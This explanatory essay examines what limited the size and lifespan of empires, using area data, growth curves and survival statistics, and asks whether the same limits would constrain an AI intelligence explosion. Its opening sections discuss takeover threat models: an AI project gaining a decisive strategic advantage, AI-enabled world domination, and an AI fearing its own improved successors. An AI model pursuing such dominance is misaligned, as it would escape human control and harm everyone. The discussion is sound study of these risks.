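# What limited the size of empires, and would AI remove the limit?

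## What is being tested, and why does AI bring it up?

An empire is a large polity that rules many peoples or formerly separate territories. A polity is any independent political unit, from a village to an empire. The record size for an empire rose over the centuries, but no empire has covered the whole inhabited world, and even the largest broke up.

Most explanations point to either an internal or an external limit. Internal limits arise because it is difficult for a polity to maintain control, gather information and secure cooperation when messages travel slowly and governors have their own plans. External limits come from other polities, which resist the empire, conquer it or outcompete it.

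This historical question now also matters to the debate about an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI improves AI ever faster. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months. Some sceptics answer that organizations are already self-improving intelligences larger than any person, and that they have not grown without limit.

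### The argument from organizations

The sceptics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organizations think better than individual people do.
2. Organizations also improve their own methods. They reorganize, train their staff and buy better tools.
3. No organization has run away. Firms and empires have grown for a while, then levelled off or collapsed.
4. So self-improvement does not have to end in an explosion, and perhaps AI will level off too.

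Laboratory experiments provide decent evidence that groups outthink individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) surveys experiments going back to the 1920s, and groups did better than individuals in most of them. In a 1932 study, Shaw gave spatial, logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. On the problems that anyone managed to solve, the groups succeeded much more often. Adding people did not always help. When Taylor and Faust tested people on "twenty questions" in 1952, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

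Large organizations are also strong at some tasks but ordinary at others. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could find its best player but would not play far above that person's level. But Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can divide the work. AISafety.info makes the same point in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, describing corporations as close to "collective" superintelligence but lacking the "speed" and "quality" kinds. For example, ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

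Not everyone thinks these shortfalls are serious. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) counts corporations as artificial agents that already share the planet with people, and considers the risk of an AI takeover very small.

An organization needs only the skills its goals call for and can hire the ones it lacks, so I think the common reply to the sceptics, that organizations are too narrow to count, is weak. People who make this reply point out that an oil company does not compose music or prove theorems, whereas the AI in question would be good at nearly everything. I think the reply is even weaker against empires, which employed engineers, poets, astronomers and generals.

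A better reply concerns how deep the improvement goes. Most of the thinking in an organization happens in human brains, which it cannot redesign. A ministry can adopt better filing and stricter examinations, but its clerks still have the brains they were born with. Arbital adds that companies rarely try even the improvements open to them. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers. Attempts at reform tend to end in more bureaucracy. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be working on the part that organizations have to leave alone. (Modern organizations do some of their thinking on computers, which they can reprogram, so the contrast is less sharp for them than it was for Rome.)

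François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, brought empires into the argument in a 2017 essay. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length. Chollet calls military empires "recursively self-expanding" because a larger empire has more military means to expand further. He argues that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions keep all such systems from growing exponentially in practice.

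MIRI responds that positive feedback loops are everywhere and that their speed is what matters. A fission bomb, for example, is a positive feedback loop. MIRI also points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. That example refutes the claim that no self-improving system sustains exponential growth. It is weaker evidence against the argument from organizations, because world output belongs to no single organization and kept growing while particular empires fell.

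Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that technology already helps to improve technology without any explosion, so anyone who predicts one needs evidence that AI will improve AI quickly. Grace also rewrites the standard argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still holds. Since few people expect corporations to end the world, anyone making the argument has to say what sets AI apart.

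*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that corporations are the wrong organizations to look at because governments are more powerful, have built nuclear arsenals, and would not let a company have one. This is a good reason to study empires. A company may stay within bounds because a state constrains it, but the great empires had no higher authority to constrain them.

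### Why the cause matters

In Chollet's list, bottlenecks and diminishing returns mostly arise inside a system, while counter-reactions come from outside it. Mixing these two kinds of cause doesn't weaken the historical claim that empires stayed limited in size, but it matters a great deal when inferring from empires to AI.

If internal problems limited the size of empires, the comparison tells us about AI only if AI would have similar problems. Arbital gives several reasons to think they would be smaller for AI: it could think faster, enlarge a single mind instead of hiring more people who must talk to one another, and run copies that share its aims. But at least one problem might remain. The legal scholar Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successors, much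 as an emperor had reason to fear a frontier general to whom he gave a better army. If Salib is right, the internal problems of empires are more relevant to AI than Arbital's list suggests.

If rivals stopped empires from growing, the inference holds for AI only if AI also faces rivals of comparable strength. Arbital notes that corporations face other companies of equal size, larger alliances, and governments that can punish a chief executive personally, all made up of humans who think at about the same speed. It warns that AI projects might not stay so evenly matched. If one project is two months ahead when its AI begins to improve itself, and that AI thinks far faster than people do, two months could be an enormous lead. The external limit carries over to AI fairly well if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If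 somebody does gain one, the same history becomes alarming, because it would mean that only rivals had been holding empires back.

A third possibility is that empires ran out of land worth taking. A state that lives on grain taxes gains little from desert or tundra, and it might stop at the edge of the farmland even with loyal governors and no enemies. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* draws a similar distinction between internal drivers of social complexity, such as population growth and information processing, and external ones, such as environmental risk, and doubts that any single factor is enough. Geography has a larger place in theories of how states began. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, lists a test of circumscription theory, the idea that early states formed where mountains, sea or desert kept defeated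 farmers from moving away. But that theory doesn't explain where empires stopped. For that, one would have to show that imperial borders settled along the edges of good land more than against other states or at some distance from the capital.

In AI, the counterpart of scarce land would be a shortage of room for improvement. Grace calls this room "headroom". Noughts and crosses has little of it, because nobody can play much better than a careful human. Grace guesses that many important tasks have plenty of headroom, though that is not obvious.

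### What each explanation predicts

The clearest way to define the two limits is to imagine an empire with every other polity removed. If it would still stop growing or fall apart because of problems with control and cooperation, the limit is internal, and if it would carry on, the limit is external. By this definition, a rebellious province is an internal problem, at least until the rebels have a polity of their own.

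That experiment has never happened in full, but history offers partial versions: rivals sometimes collapse, communication sometimes gets faster, and polities age. Age matters because it may affect a polity's hazard, the chance that a polity still standing ends in the next year or other short period. If hazard stays at 1 percent a year, an empire aged 300 has the same chance of surviving another decade as one aged 30, about 90 percent. If internal decay builds up, the older empire should be less likely to survive.

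| | Internal limit | External limit | Shortage of valuable land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals disappear | Growth still stops, and provinces still break away | Growth continues until a new rival appears | Growth continues only as far as the good land |
| Communication gets faster | The largest workable size goes up | Little change if rivals gain equally | Little change, unless poor land becomes worth holding |
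| The polity ages | Hazard rises, if decay accumulates | Hazard follows the neighbours' strength, not age | Little change, unless the land wears out |

Each of these tests can mislead. Neighbours tend to attack states that are already weak, so a chronicle may record a conquest where most of the damage came from within. An empire whose enemies have had two centuries to copy its army could face a rising hazard without any internal decay. Faster communication helps rebels as well as governors.

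Removing rivals is the hardest case to interpret, because rivals may help hold an empire together as well as limit its size. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reports that Turchin and Gavrilets treat warfare as the driver of hierarchical societies and very large empires. If a common enemy holds an empire together, its provinces may drift apart once that enemy is gone. An observer would then conclude that the empire's limit had always been internal, when in fact it had lost an outside source of cohesion. So no single row of the table can settle the question, though agreement across all three would be fairly strong evidence.

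### What territory measures

Datasets usually identify empires by their area on historical maps, but area is a poor measure of intelligence or capability. A conqueror can double an empire's territory in a decade without making its government any better at solving problems, and a state can get much better at taxing, counting and planning without gaining territory.

Seshat, a databank that codes more than 1,500 variables for hundreds of past polities, lets researchers check how closely a polity's area matches its capability. Earlier work condensed 51 of the variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, writing and money. A single axis accounted for 77 percent of the variation in all nine, and territory correlates strongly with it. So across the whole range from villages to empires, area is some indication of capability.

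*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) examines variation that that single axis leaves out. On the next axis, territory and writing have the largest weights, in opposite directions. On average, polities first grew in scale, then developed mainly in writing, money and texts, and then grew in scale again. During the middle phase, area is an especially poor guide to what a government can do.

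Shin and colleagues suggest that growth in scale stalls until information processing catches up, which would be an internal limit, and that this could help explain collapses with no evident external cause. I would not rely heavily on this, because the second axis accounts for only 6 percent of the variation, and we can't tell from an average sequence across many polities what stopped any one of them.

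Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, also treat scale and information processing separately. They followed 25 regions from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE and found a general drift towards more of both, with a lot of scatter. They tracked regions rather than polities, so the data for Latium, the area around Rome, start in 700 BCE and continue past the fall of the western empire. Capability could keep accumulating in a region while the polities that ruled it came and went.

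A limit on lifespan also differs from a limit on size. Venice stayed fairly small and lasted about a thousand years, while Alexander's empire reached India and began to break up as soon as he died. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* notes separately that no government has ever held power over everybody and that governments do not seem to last forever. The paper says it is plausible, though not probable, that technological and economic change will end both patterns.

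For AI, a limit on size would be much more reassuring than a limit on lifespan, because it would mean that growth levels off. Even then, the ceiling could be very high, and MIRI warns against inferring "harmless" from "bounded". With only a limit on lifespan, a power could use AI to dominate the world for a century before falling apart, and by then it would have done most of what people fear from an intelligence explosion.

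## How large did empires get?

Much of the quantitative work on the size of empires goes back to the political scientist Rein Taagepera. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) traced borders in historical atlases with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside a traced outline. On some maps he counted grid squares instead. He produced growth curves for more than 100 empires and states, and expected errors of about 10 percent.

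Control usually faded out over some distance, even though atlases draw firm borders, so Taagepera needed rules for doubtful land. He counted a territory as conquered once it began paying tribute without interruption, and as lost once its growing autonomy became noticeable, even if it still paid homage to the emperor. The second rule can greatly reduce an empire's measured area. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) lists the Caliphate at 4.6 million square kilometres in 847, when its formal claims covered 9.5 million.

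Deserts are harder to measure, because often nobody governed them. A companion paper, Taagepera's *Size and Duration of Empires Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (1978), gives Egypt 1.0 million square kilometres in 1450 BCE, plus or minus 0.3 million. The high figure includes much desert and places the pharaoh's army visited on a single campaign, while the low one includes only land that Egypt controlled well.

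Taagepera would rather have measured the power of empires than their area, but he considered historical estimates of power "pure guessing" and those of population "largely guessing". He defended area by arguing that a large empire without power would not stay large for long. That is reasonable, but his curves still leave out how many people an empire ruled, how rich they were and how much the capital could make them do.

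### The records

By Taagepera's figures, five empires in turn set clear new records for size after 600 BCE. The table compares these figures with those from *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), a newer, openly available set of digital borders covering more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024.

| Empire and approximate peak | Taagepera (million km²) | Bennett and colleagues (million km²) |
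|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia, 500 BCE | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Xiongnu (steppe nomads north of China), 180 BCE | 9 | 5.1 |
| Caliphate, 750 CE | 11 | 9.9 |
| Mongol Empire, 1300 | 24 | 28.0 |
| British Empire, 1920 | 35 | 36.8 |

Alexander's empire never quite reached the size of the Persian empire it took over. Rome, at about 4.4 million square kilometres, was the world's largest empire for only about two centuries, after Han China fell apart.

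Bennett and colleagues recomputed Taagepera's tables from their own borders in Cliopatria and found "no essential difference" in the overall curve. The two sets of figures are not fully independent, because both projects drew on editions of the same two general atlases, although Cliopatria's compilers also checked specialised regional sources. A better test is their comparison with Seshat, the historical databank, whose separate estimates matched closely and explained nearly 90 percent of the variance. The worst disagreements concern the steppe. Cliopatria's highest figure for the Xiongnu, in a table with entries every 50 years, is only a little over half of Taagepera's.

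Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on an ancient historian's blog, questions the entry for the empire of the Medes in Iran, to which Taagepera gave 3 million square kilometres in 600 BCE. Specialists began to doubt in the 1980s that this empire existed, because archaeologists have found no monumental buildings, standard storehouses or royal stamps from it. Cliopatria still includes a Median kingdom of 2.2 million square kilometres. The post also adds up the areas of the modern countries that Achaemenid Persia once ruled and gets 6.9 million square kilometres, compared with the 5.5 million that Taagepera took from a 1968 atlas.

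Later researchers revised some of his areas, often by about half, and Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020) criticizes those researchers for not saying which maps they trusted. So a 20 percent difference between two ancient empires means very little. But the British Empire was more than six times the size of the Persian Empire, and no plausible correction would remove that difference.

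### Three jumps

Taagepera saw three sudden increases in the record size of empires, around 3000 BCE, 600 BCE and 1600 CE, and proposed a different cause for each.

Before the first jump, no polity seems to have been much larger than 10,000 square kilometres, the size of a large district in Egypt. The kingdoms of Upper and Lower Egypt were each about ten times that size, and together they covered 250,000 square kilometres. Taagepera attributes this growth to cities and their specialised occupations, which gave a ruler a centre from which to organise the countryside. But rulers had not yet found a way to delegate power and take it back, so a governor nobody watched closely tended to become an independent prince. For more than two thousand years, the largest empires stayed below about 1.4 million square kilometres.

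The second jump came when rulers learned to delegate. Persia divided its empire into provinces under governors. *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)*, a chapter of the 2024 book *More People, Fewer States* by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, adds that Persia split power within each province and sped up messages with relays of horses. China later gave each province three officials with separate duties, who watched one another. The low points of the record changed as much as the peaks. Before 600 BCE the world's largest empire repeatedly covered less than 0.5 million square kilometres. Afterwards it never covered less than about 2.3 million, even when the great empires had broken up. If the Medes, whose empire is doubtful, are left out, the jump comes half a century later and is steeper.

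*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* plots Taagepera's data and interprets such jumps using an idea from research on cities. Occasionally a city far outgrows all earlier ones, others catch up, and then none gets much bigger until conditions change. Any such limit on empires must have been loose, though. In the late 1100s the largest, the Jurchen empire in northern China, covered 2.3 million square kilometres. A century later the Mongols ruled ten times as much, with technology and organisation that Taagepera considered no different in kind from those of the Persians. If the methods of government stayed roughly the same, they can't explain a tenfold difference in size.

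The third jump is the least certain, and Taagepera has changed his account of it. In 1978 he attributed it to a gap in technology. When technology changes slowly, a conqueror's neighbours have time to copy his weapons. He suggested that from about 1600 Europeans conquered faster than their techniques could spread, so they met weaker opposition the further they went. By 1997 he was stressing the magnetic compass and the telegraph. In *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) date the new phase from 1800 and attribute it to steamships and the telegraph.

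The later date doesn't explain a good deal of earlier growth. Russia already covered 14 million square kilometres in 1689, and Spain covered nearly as much in 1780, when both relied on horses and sails. Britain had 23 million by 1850, before any telegraph cable had crossed an ocean.

Which cause is right matters because cities, delegation and fast messages all relax an internal limit, while a technology gap relaxes an external one. Taagepera predicted in 1978 that colonial empires would shrink once the conquered caught up. He found all these causes by looking for an invention of about the right date, and three jumps are too few to test them. He also says he will not discuss how states limit one another, so the absence of rivals from most of his explanations is not evidence that rivals were unimportant.

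### How divided was the world?

The area of the largest empire tells us nothing about everybody else. For a measure of the whole world, Taagepera borrowed a formula from the study of political parties, the effective number of polities:

N = A² / ΣAi²

A is the total area, Ai is the area of one polity, and Σ means the sum of the squares of all the areas. Suppose four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land. Their squares are 2,025, 841, 441 and 25, which add up to 3,332. Dividing 100², or 10,000, by 3,332 gives 3.0, so this world is as concentrated as one with three equal polities.

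Squaring the shares makes small polities almost irrelevant to N, which helps because historians know least about them. In the example, leaving out the smallest polity's square barely changes the answer. But very different worlds can have the same N. Shares of 34, 33 and 33 percent, which look like a balance of power, also give 3.0. So does a world that looks like domination, in which one polity has 53 percent and six others divide the rest. We therefore can't tell from N alone whether rivals were limiting any polity's growth.

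Taagepera applied the formula to all dry land except Antarctica, about 133 million square kilometres. He treated blank areas on the maps as many tiny polities, some no bigger than a family. N was 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was near its peak. By 1995 it had risen to only 24, although there were about 200 states.

Over five thousand years, N fell roughly exponentially. Taagepera's best fit was

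NA = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

where NA is the effective number by area and t is the year CE. On this curve the number halves about every 365 years. The r² is 0.90, meaning that the curve accounts for 90 percent of the variation. For 1995 it gives 29, fairly close to the measured 24.

The curve reaches an NA of 1, meaning a single world polity, around 3800. Taagepera puts the chance of one by then at 50 percent. Individual values differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten, and the curve takes about 1,200 years to fall by that much, so the date could easily be off by a millennium. He considers even a brief world state before 2600 highly unlikely.

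Taagepera himself warns that "extrapolation is not prediction" and that nobody has yet worked out a mechanism that would produce the exponential trend. He also recalls that in 1967 Raoul Naroll saw an even chance of a world state by 2200. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

The r² is also less impressive than it sounds, because any series that falls from about a million to 24 will fit a falling curve fairly well. The million is a guess. Taagepera assumed one independent group for every 100 square kilometres, an area that a person can walk across in two hours. The opening chapter of *More People, Fewer States* gives a much lower starting figure of "tens of thousands" of tribes and states 5,000 years ago.

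The book also gives new dates for a single world state. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) extrapolates the effective number of states, which falls to one around 3700 by area and around 5000 by population. Another chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024), extrapolates the top state's share and gets 4400 by area and 5300 by population. None of these dates deserves much confidence, because four reasonable extrapolations of the same history differ by up to 1,600 years. Taagepera and Nemčok make only the weaker claim that a world state is highly unlikely much before 3000.

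In a review of the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch thinks it overlooks that states have largely accepted a norm against taking territory by force since 1945. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown much since then, and Gleditsch thinks further splits are more likely than further expansion. If he is right, one of the main causes of the trend may already be gone.

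### People instead of land

Measured by population, however, the effective number fell to roughly 5 by about 100 CE and has had no overall trend since. It returned to about 5 after 1800, then rose to 15 by 1995. The largest states have far more land than the largest states of Roman times, but the world's population is no more concentrated in a few states than it was then.

Taagepera nevertheless fitted an exponential curve to the population figures too, with a lower r² of 0.68. The curve gives 29 for the year 100, when the actual value was about 5, and 6 for 1995, when it was 15. Its downward slope comes from the first three thousand years of data, so extending it to the year 5000 assumes that a decline that stopped 1,900 years ago will resume.

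China accounts for much of the difference between empires' size by land area and their size by population. The territory of today's China held about 35 percent of humanity in 200 CE and 37 percent in 1800, but only 21 percent in 1995. In 800 the Caliphate covered far more land than Tang China but had about 34 million people to China's 50 million.

More generally, empires formed where people already lived. *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology*, another chapter of the 2024 book, reports that by the year 1 the top five empires held half the world's population on a tenth of its land. It proposes a square root law, under which an empire with 9 percent of the land (0.09) should have about 30 percent of the people (0.3). Steppe empires are exceptions because they had so much land and so few people.

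Taagepera originally gave little justification for the square root. He reasoned that the effective number by population should lie between 1 and the effective number by area, and with nothing else to go on, he took the geometric mean of the two. The data came out close to it, so it is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't explain why empires stop growing.

States learned to rule far more people, even though the largest state's share of world population stayed flat. In 1995, 21 percent of the world's population was more than a billion people, over twenty times the population of Tang China. But the rest of the world grew too, and no state permanently increased its share. One would expect this if rival states improved at about the same pace, though differences in birth rates would also produce it.

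### Records made of empty land

Many empires reached record sizes by including land where hardly anybody lived. Taagepera traces this practice back to Sargon of Akkad, who added the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria to his empire more than four thousand years ago. In *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) describe much of the Mongol Empire as thinly populated land under superficial tribute.

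Britain's record depends on the same kind of land. Canada and Australia together cover about 17.7 million square kilometres, half of the empire's peak area, and much of that is tundra and desert. Without them, Britain's peak area would be well below the Mongols'. Taagepera counts both countries as British until they joined the United Nations in 1945, although they had run their own domestic affairs for decades.

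An empire can also decline without its total area shrinking. The Ottoman Empire covered 5.2 million square kilometres at its peak in 1683 and again in 1850. In between, it lost Hungary, Greece and the Crimea, and made up the difference largely in Sudan and the Sahara.

Empires may have stopped growing because they ran out of land worth taking. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations*, find that the population density of the most populous states stayed between 5 and 10 people per square kilometre from 3000 BCE to 500 CE, even as world density rose. They suggest that expanding into emptier regions may not have been worthwhile. However, a modern state can hold such regions, perhaps because it meets so little resistance there. Russia has 9 people per square kilometre, against a world average of 60.

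States have now claimed nearly all the empty land outside Antarctica, so an empire could set a new size record only by taking land from other states, or "from someone else's hide", as Taagepera puts it. This is another reason to distrust the extrapolations, because they project forward a trend that included a lot of easily acquired land.

### The S-shaped curve

Individual empires often grew along an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. They started slowly, sped up and then levelled off. The usual equation is

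dS/dt = kS(1 − S/M)

where S is the empire's size, M is its ceiling and k is its early growth rate. While S is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and stops when S reaches M. Taagepera found that Rome, the Ottoman Empire, Russia and the United States followed this pattern well. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empires*, compare it with a colony of bacteria that has plenty of food but limited space.

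A good fit shows that growth slowed as the empire got bigger, but not why. Suppose an empire of size S gains land at a rate aS, because a larger empire can raise larger armies, and something holds it back at a rate bS². Its size then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of a/b. The bS² term could represent governors becoming harder to supervise, neighbours banding together against a growing threat, or good farmland running out. All three give exactly the same curve, so the sizes recorded in an atlas can't show which one slowed the growth.

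The early part of the curve is even less informative, because an empire that will stop at 5 million square kilometres and one that will stop at 50 million can grow in almost the same way while both are well below their ceilings.

Some fitted curves assume a ceiling on empire size instead of estimating it from the data. When Taagepera fitted a logistic curve to the peaks in the combined area of the three largest empires, he set the ceiling at 133 million square kilometres because that is all the land there is. The data determined only how quickly the curve approached that ceiling. His projection that three states would hold 75 percent of the land by the year 3000 therefore assumes that only the size of the Earth would limit them.

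Rome's area levelled off at about 4.4 million square kilometres and stayed near that level for most of the next three centuries. It is hard to tell from the plateau alone what stopped the growth, because by then Rome faced several possible limits. Parthia, and later Sasanian Persia, lay to the east, the Sahara lay to the south, and Roman generals kept marching on the capital to make themselves emperor.

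## Did empires become more fragile with age?

Comparing many polities by age might show whether empires grew weaker over time, which Rome's long plateau can't. If internal decay builds up, a polity's risk of ending should rise with age. Researchers have looked for this rise with survival analysis, the statistics demographers use to study human deaths. The best-known study found that the risk rises for about two centuries, but two studies of empires found that it doesn't rise at all.

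### Risk and survival

Survival analysis describes lifespans with two curves, which *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) defines for human deaths. For polities, the survival curve S(t) gives the share that last at least t years. The hazard h(t), the risk for polities that have reached age t, is

h(t) = f(t)/S(t)

Here f(t) is the share of all polities that end per year around age t. Very few empires end at age 600, mostly because very few reach it. Dividing by S(t) corrects for this.

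If the hazard is the same number λ at every age, the surviving share shrinks by the same proportion every year:

dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt)

Lifespans then follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ. Statisticians call this distribution "memoryless" because a polity's age does not affect how much longer it will last.

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman fitted an exponential curve to the lifespans of 41 empires from Taagepera's data for 3000 BCE to 600 CE. The mean lifespan was about 220 years, so an empire's yearly risk of ending was 1/220, or 0.45 percent. The chance of lasting 200 years was e^(−200/220), or 40 percent. An empire that had already lasted 200 years had the same 40 percent chance of lasting another 200.

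In Arbesman's data, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 18 of the 41 empires lasted at least 200 years, close to the 16 or 17 that the exponential formula predicts. The formula fits much worse for young empires. It predicts about eight endings in the first 50 years, but the table has only two, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia and the Middle Assyrian empire. If the risk had been constant from the start, so few early endings would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

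The shortage may come from how Taagepera built the data. He chose the "best known" empires for the earliest period, and an empire that lasts 20 years has little time to become well known. He also counts only the years an empire spends above half of its stable maximum area, which leaves out its early growth. Rome gets 400 years in the table and reaches "adulthood" around the year 0, long after it had conquered Italy. Arbesman's result therefore describes the risk to full-grown empires and provides little information about new ones.

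Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from a database that economists had compiled to study trade. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the standard deviation was 310, close to the equality expected in an exponential distribution. The median was 210 years, and an exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 207. The lifespans did not differ significantly from the exponential curve in a statistical test (p = 0.71), though Ciliberti took the curve's mean from the same data, which makes the test too lenient. If lifespans are exponential with a mean of 298 years, an empire's risk of ending is 0.34 percent a year and its chance of lasting 200 years is 51 percent.

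### Evidence that risk rises

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, instead found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They found this pattern in both 324 premodern states from a new database called MOROS (Mortality of States) and 291 polities from Seshat.

States aged differently from people. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) points out that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives far past 100. The risk to states stopped rising, which allowed a few of them to last many centuries. Scheffer and colleagues found something closer to an early advantage that wears off than to a steady decline with age.

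The team also looked for loss of resilience more directly, by measuring how quickly societies recovered from crises. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their account of the Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States, who had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each recovery was slower than the one before. That fits growing fragility, but four crises are a small sample, and the later recoveries might have been slower only because the crises were worse. The Pueblo farmers also had no empire, and they weakened over several cycles of growth and contraction, which doesn't closely match the ageing of a single state.

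### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | What counts as a lifespan | Typical lifespan | Risk as polities age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires before 600 CE | Years above half of maximum area | Mean 220 years | Constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires from all periods | Start and end dates in reference works | Mean 298, median 210 | Constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states (MOROS), 291 polities (Seshat) | Generally accepted dates, including some changes of regime | About 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then levels off |

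The studies count different things as an ending. Taagepera, whose data Arbesman used, treats successive regimes over "basically the same territory" as one polity unless there is a long gap between them, so Muscovy, the Soviet Union and the Russian Federation are a single case. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) tracks regimes more closely, and an ending can be anything from the collapse of a whole society to a coup that installs a new dynasty. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, although Rome kept its territory. Ciliberti's database mixes the two approaches, with Rome as one polity lasting more than a thousand years and every Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

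So the rising risk in MOROS may partly reflect the ageing of ruling families and constitutions, which has less to do with what limited empires. If a general deposes an emperor and then governs the same provinces through the same officials, the coup is hardly evidence that the empire had reached a limit.

Very long-lived polities also complicate estimates of lifespan. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's table and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Kemp left it out of MOROS, along with Venice and about 30 other polities, because their dates or their status as states were too doubtful. In Ciliberti's data, removing lifespans of more than 1,500 years lowers the mean from 298 years to 277.

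Arbesman's sample may also have been too small to reveal a substantial rise in risk with age. Only 15 of his empires lasted longer than 200 years, and an estimate of risk based on 15 endings could easily be off by half in either direction. Larger samples reduce this error, but they are larger because they pool polities as different as steppe confederations and maritime empires.

### The missing young states

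The most serious objection to the finding that risk rose with age is that short-lived states may be missing from the databases. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, gives several reasons to expect this. A state that collapsed after a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may call it an uprising or an interregnum instead of a state, as they might with England's republican Commonwealth, which lasted eleven years. Seshat mostly records data at hundred-year intervals, so it can miss a state that began and ended between two dates.

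Wand built a model in which the true risk is constant, at a rate λs, but the chance that a state gets into the database grows with its lifespan t:

chance of inclusion = 1 − e^(−λp·t)

Here λp sets how quickly that chance approaches certainty. Multiplying it by the exponential curve gives the lifespans that researchers would actually see:

observed lifespans ∝ e^(−λs·t) × (1 − e^(−λp·t))

To see what this does, suppose that every state has a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year and that λp is 1 percent a year. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Wand's estimates.)

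| Age at which a state ends | Chance it is in the database | True yearly risk at that age | Apparent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 50 years | 39% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 years | 63% | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 years | 86% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 400 years | 98% | 0.5% | 0.49% |

In the example, the apparent risk climbs for about two centuries and then levels off, even though no state becomes more fragile. Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern.

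When Wand fitted both models to MOROS, they did almost equally well. The models have the same number of parameters, and the data are only about 1.7 times as probable under rising risk as under constant risk with missing states (an AIC difference of about 1.1). The gap in favour of rising risk was somewhat larger for Seshat, so the bias from missing states explains those data less well.

Seshat's century-long intervals can't account for the whole rise, either. Any state that lasted at least 100 years existed at the turn of some century, so sampling once a century misses only shorter-lived states. That could create a false rise in a state's first hundred years but not in its second. To explain the rise in the second hundred years, Wand needs one of the other biases, such as poor archaeological remains, and those are harder to check.

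Wand doesn't discuss another filter in MOROS, which only includes states whose institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. That is a sensible definition of a state, but it tends to exclude conquests that ended young because they fell apart when the conqueror died. Ciliberti's database includes some very brief states, such as the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's breakaway kingdom at Palmyra, and in it the risk of ending stays constant with age. This contrast suggests that much of young states' advantage in MOROS comes from the choice of cases, though the two databases differ in too many other ways to be sure.

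Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that their selection was biased against poorly documented areas, and Wand doesn't claim to have refuted them. But at least in MOROS, the evidence for growing fragility is weak if there is a serious possibility that states are missing from the data.

Studies of "civilizations" are just as sensitive to the choice of data. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, examined civilizations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE and found that risk rose with age, as it does in humans (Type I survivorship in population biology). *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found constant risk (Type II) in its own dataset, and cites a 2023 study by Sandberg that also found no ageing. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean risk falls with age. Civilizations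 are harder to date than states, and 22 dynasties are a small sample, so none of these results can settle the dispute.

### Larger empires, but not longer-lived ones

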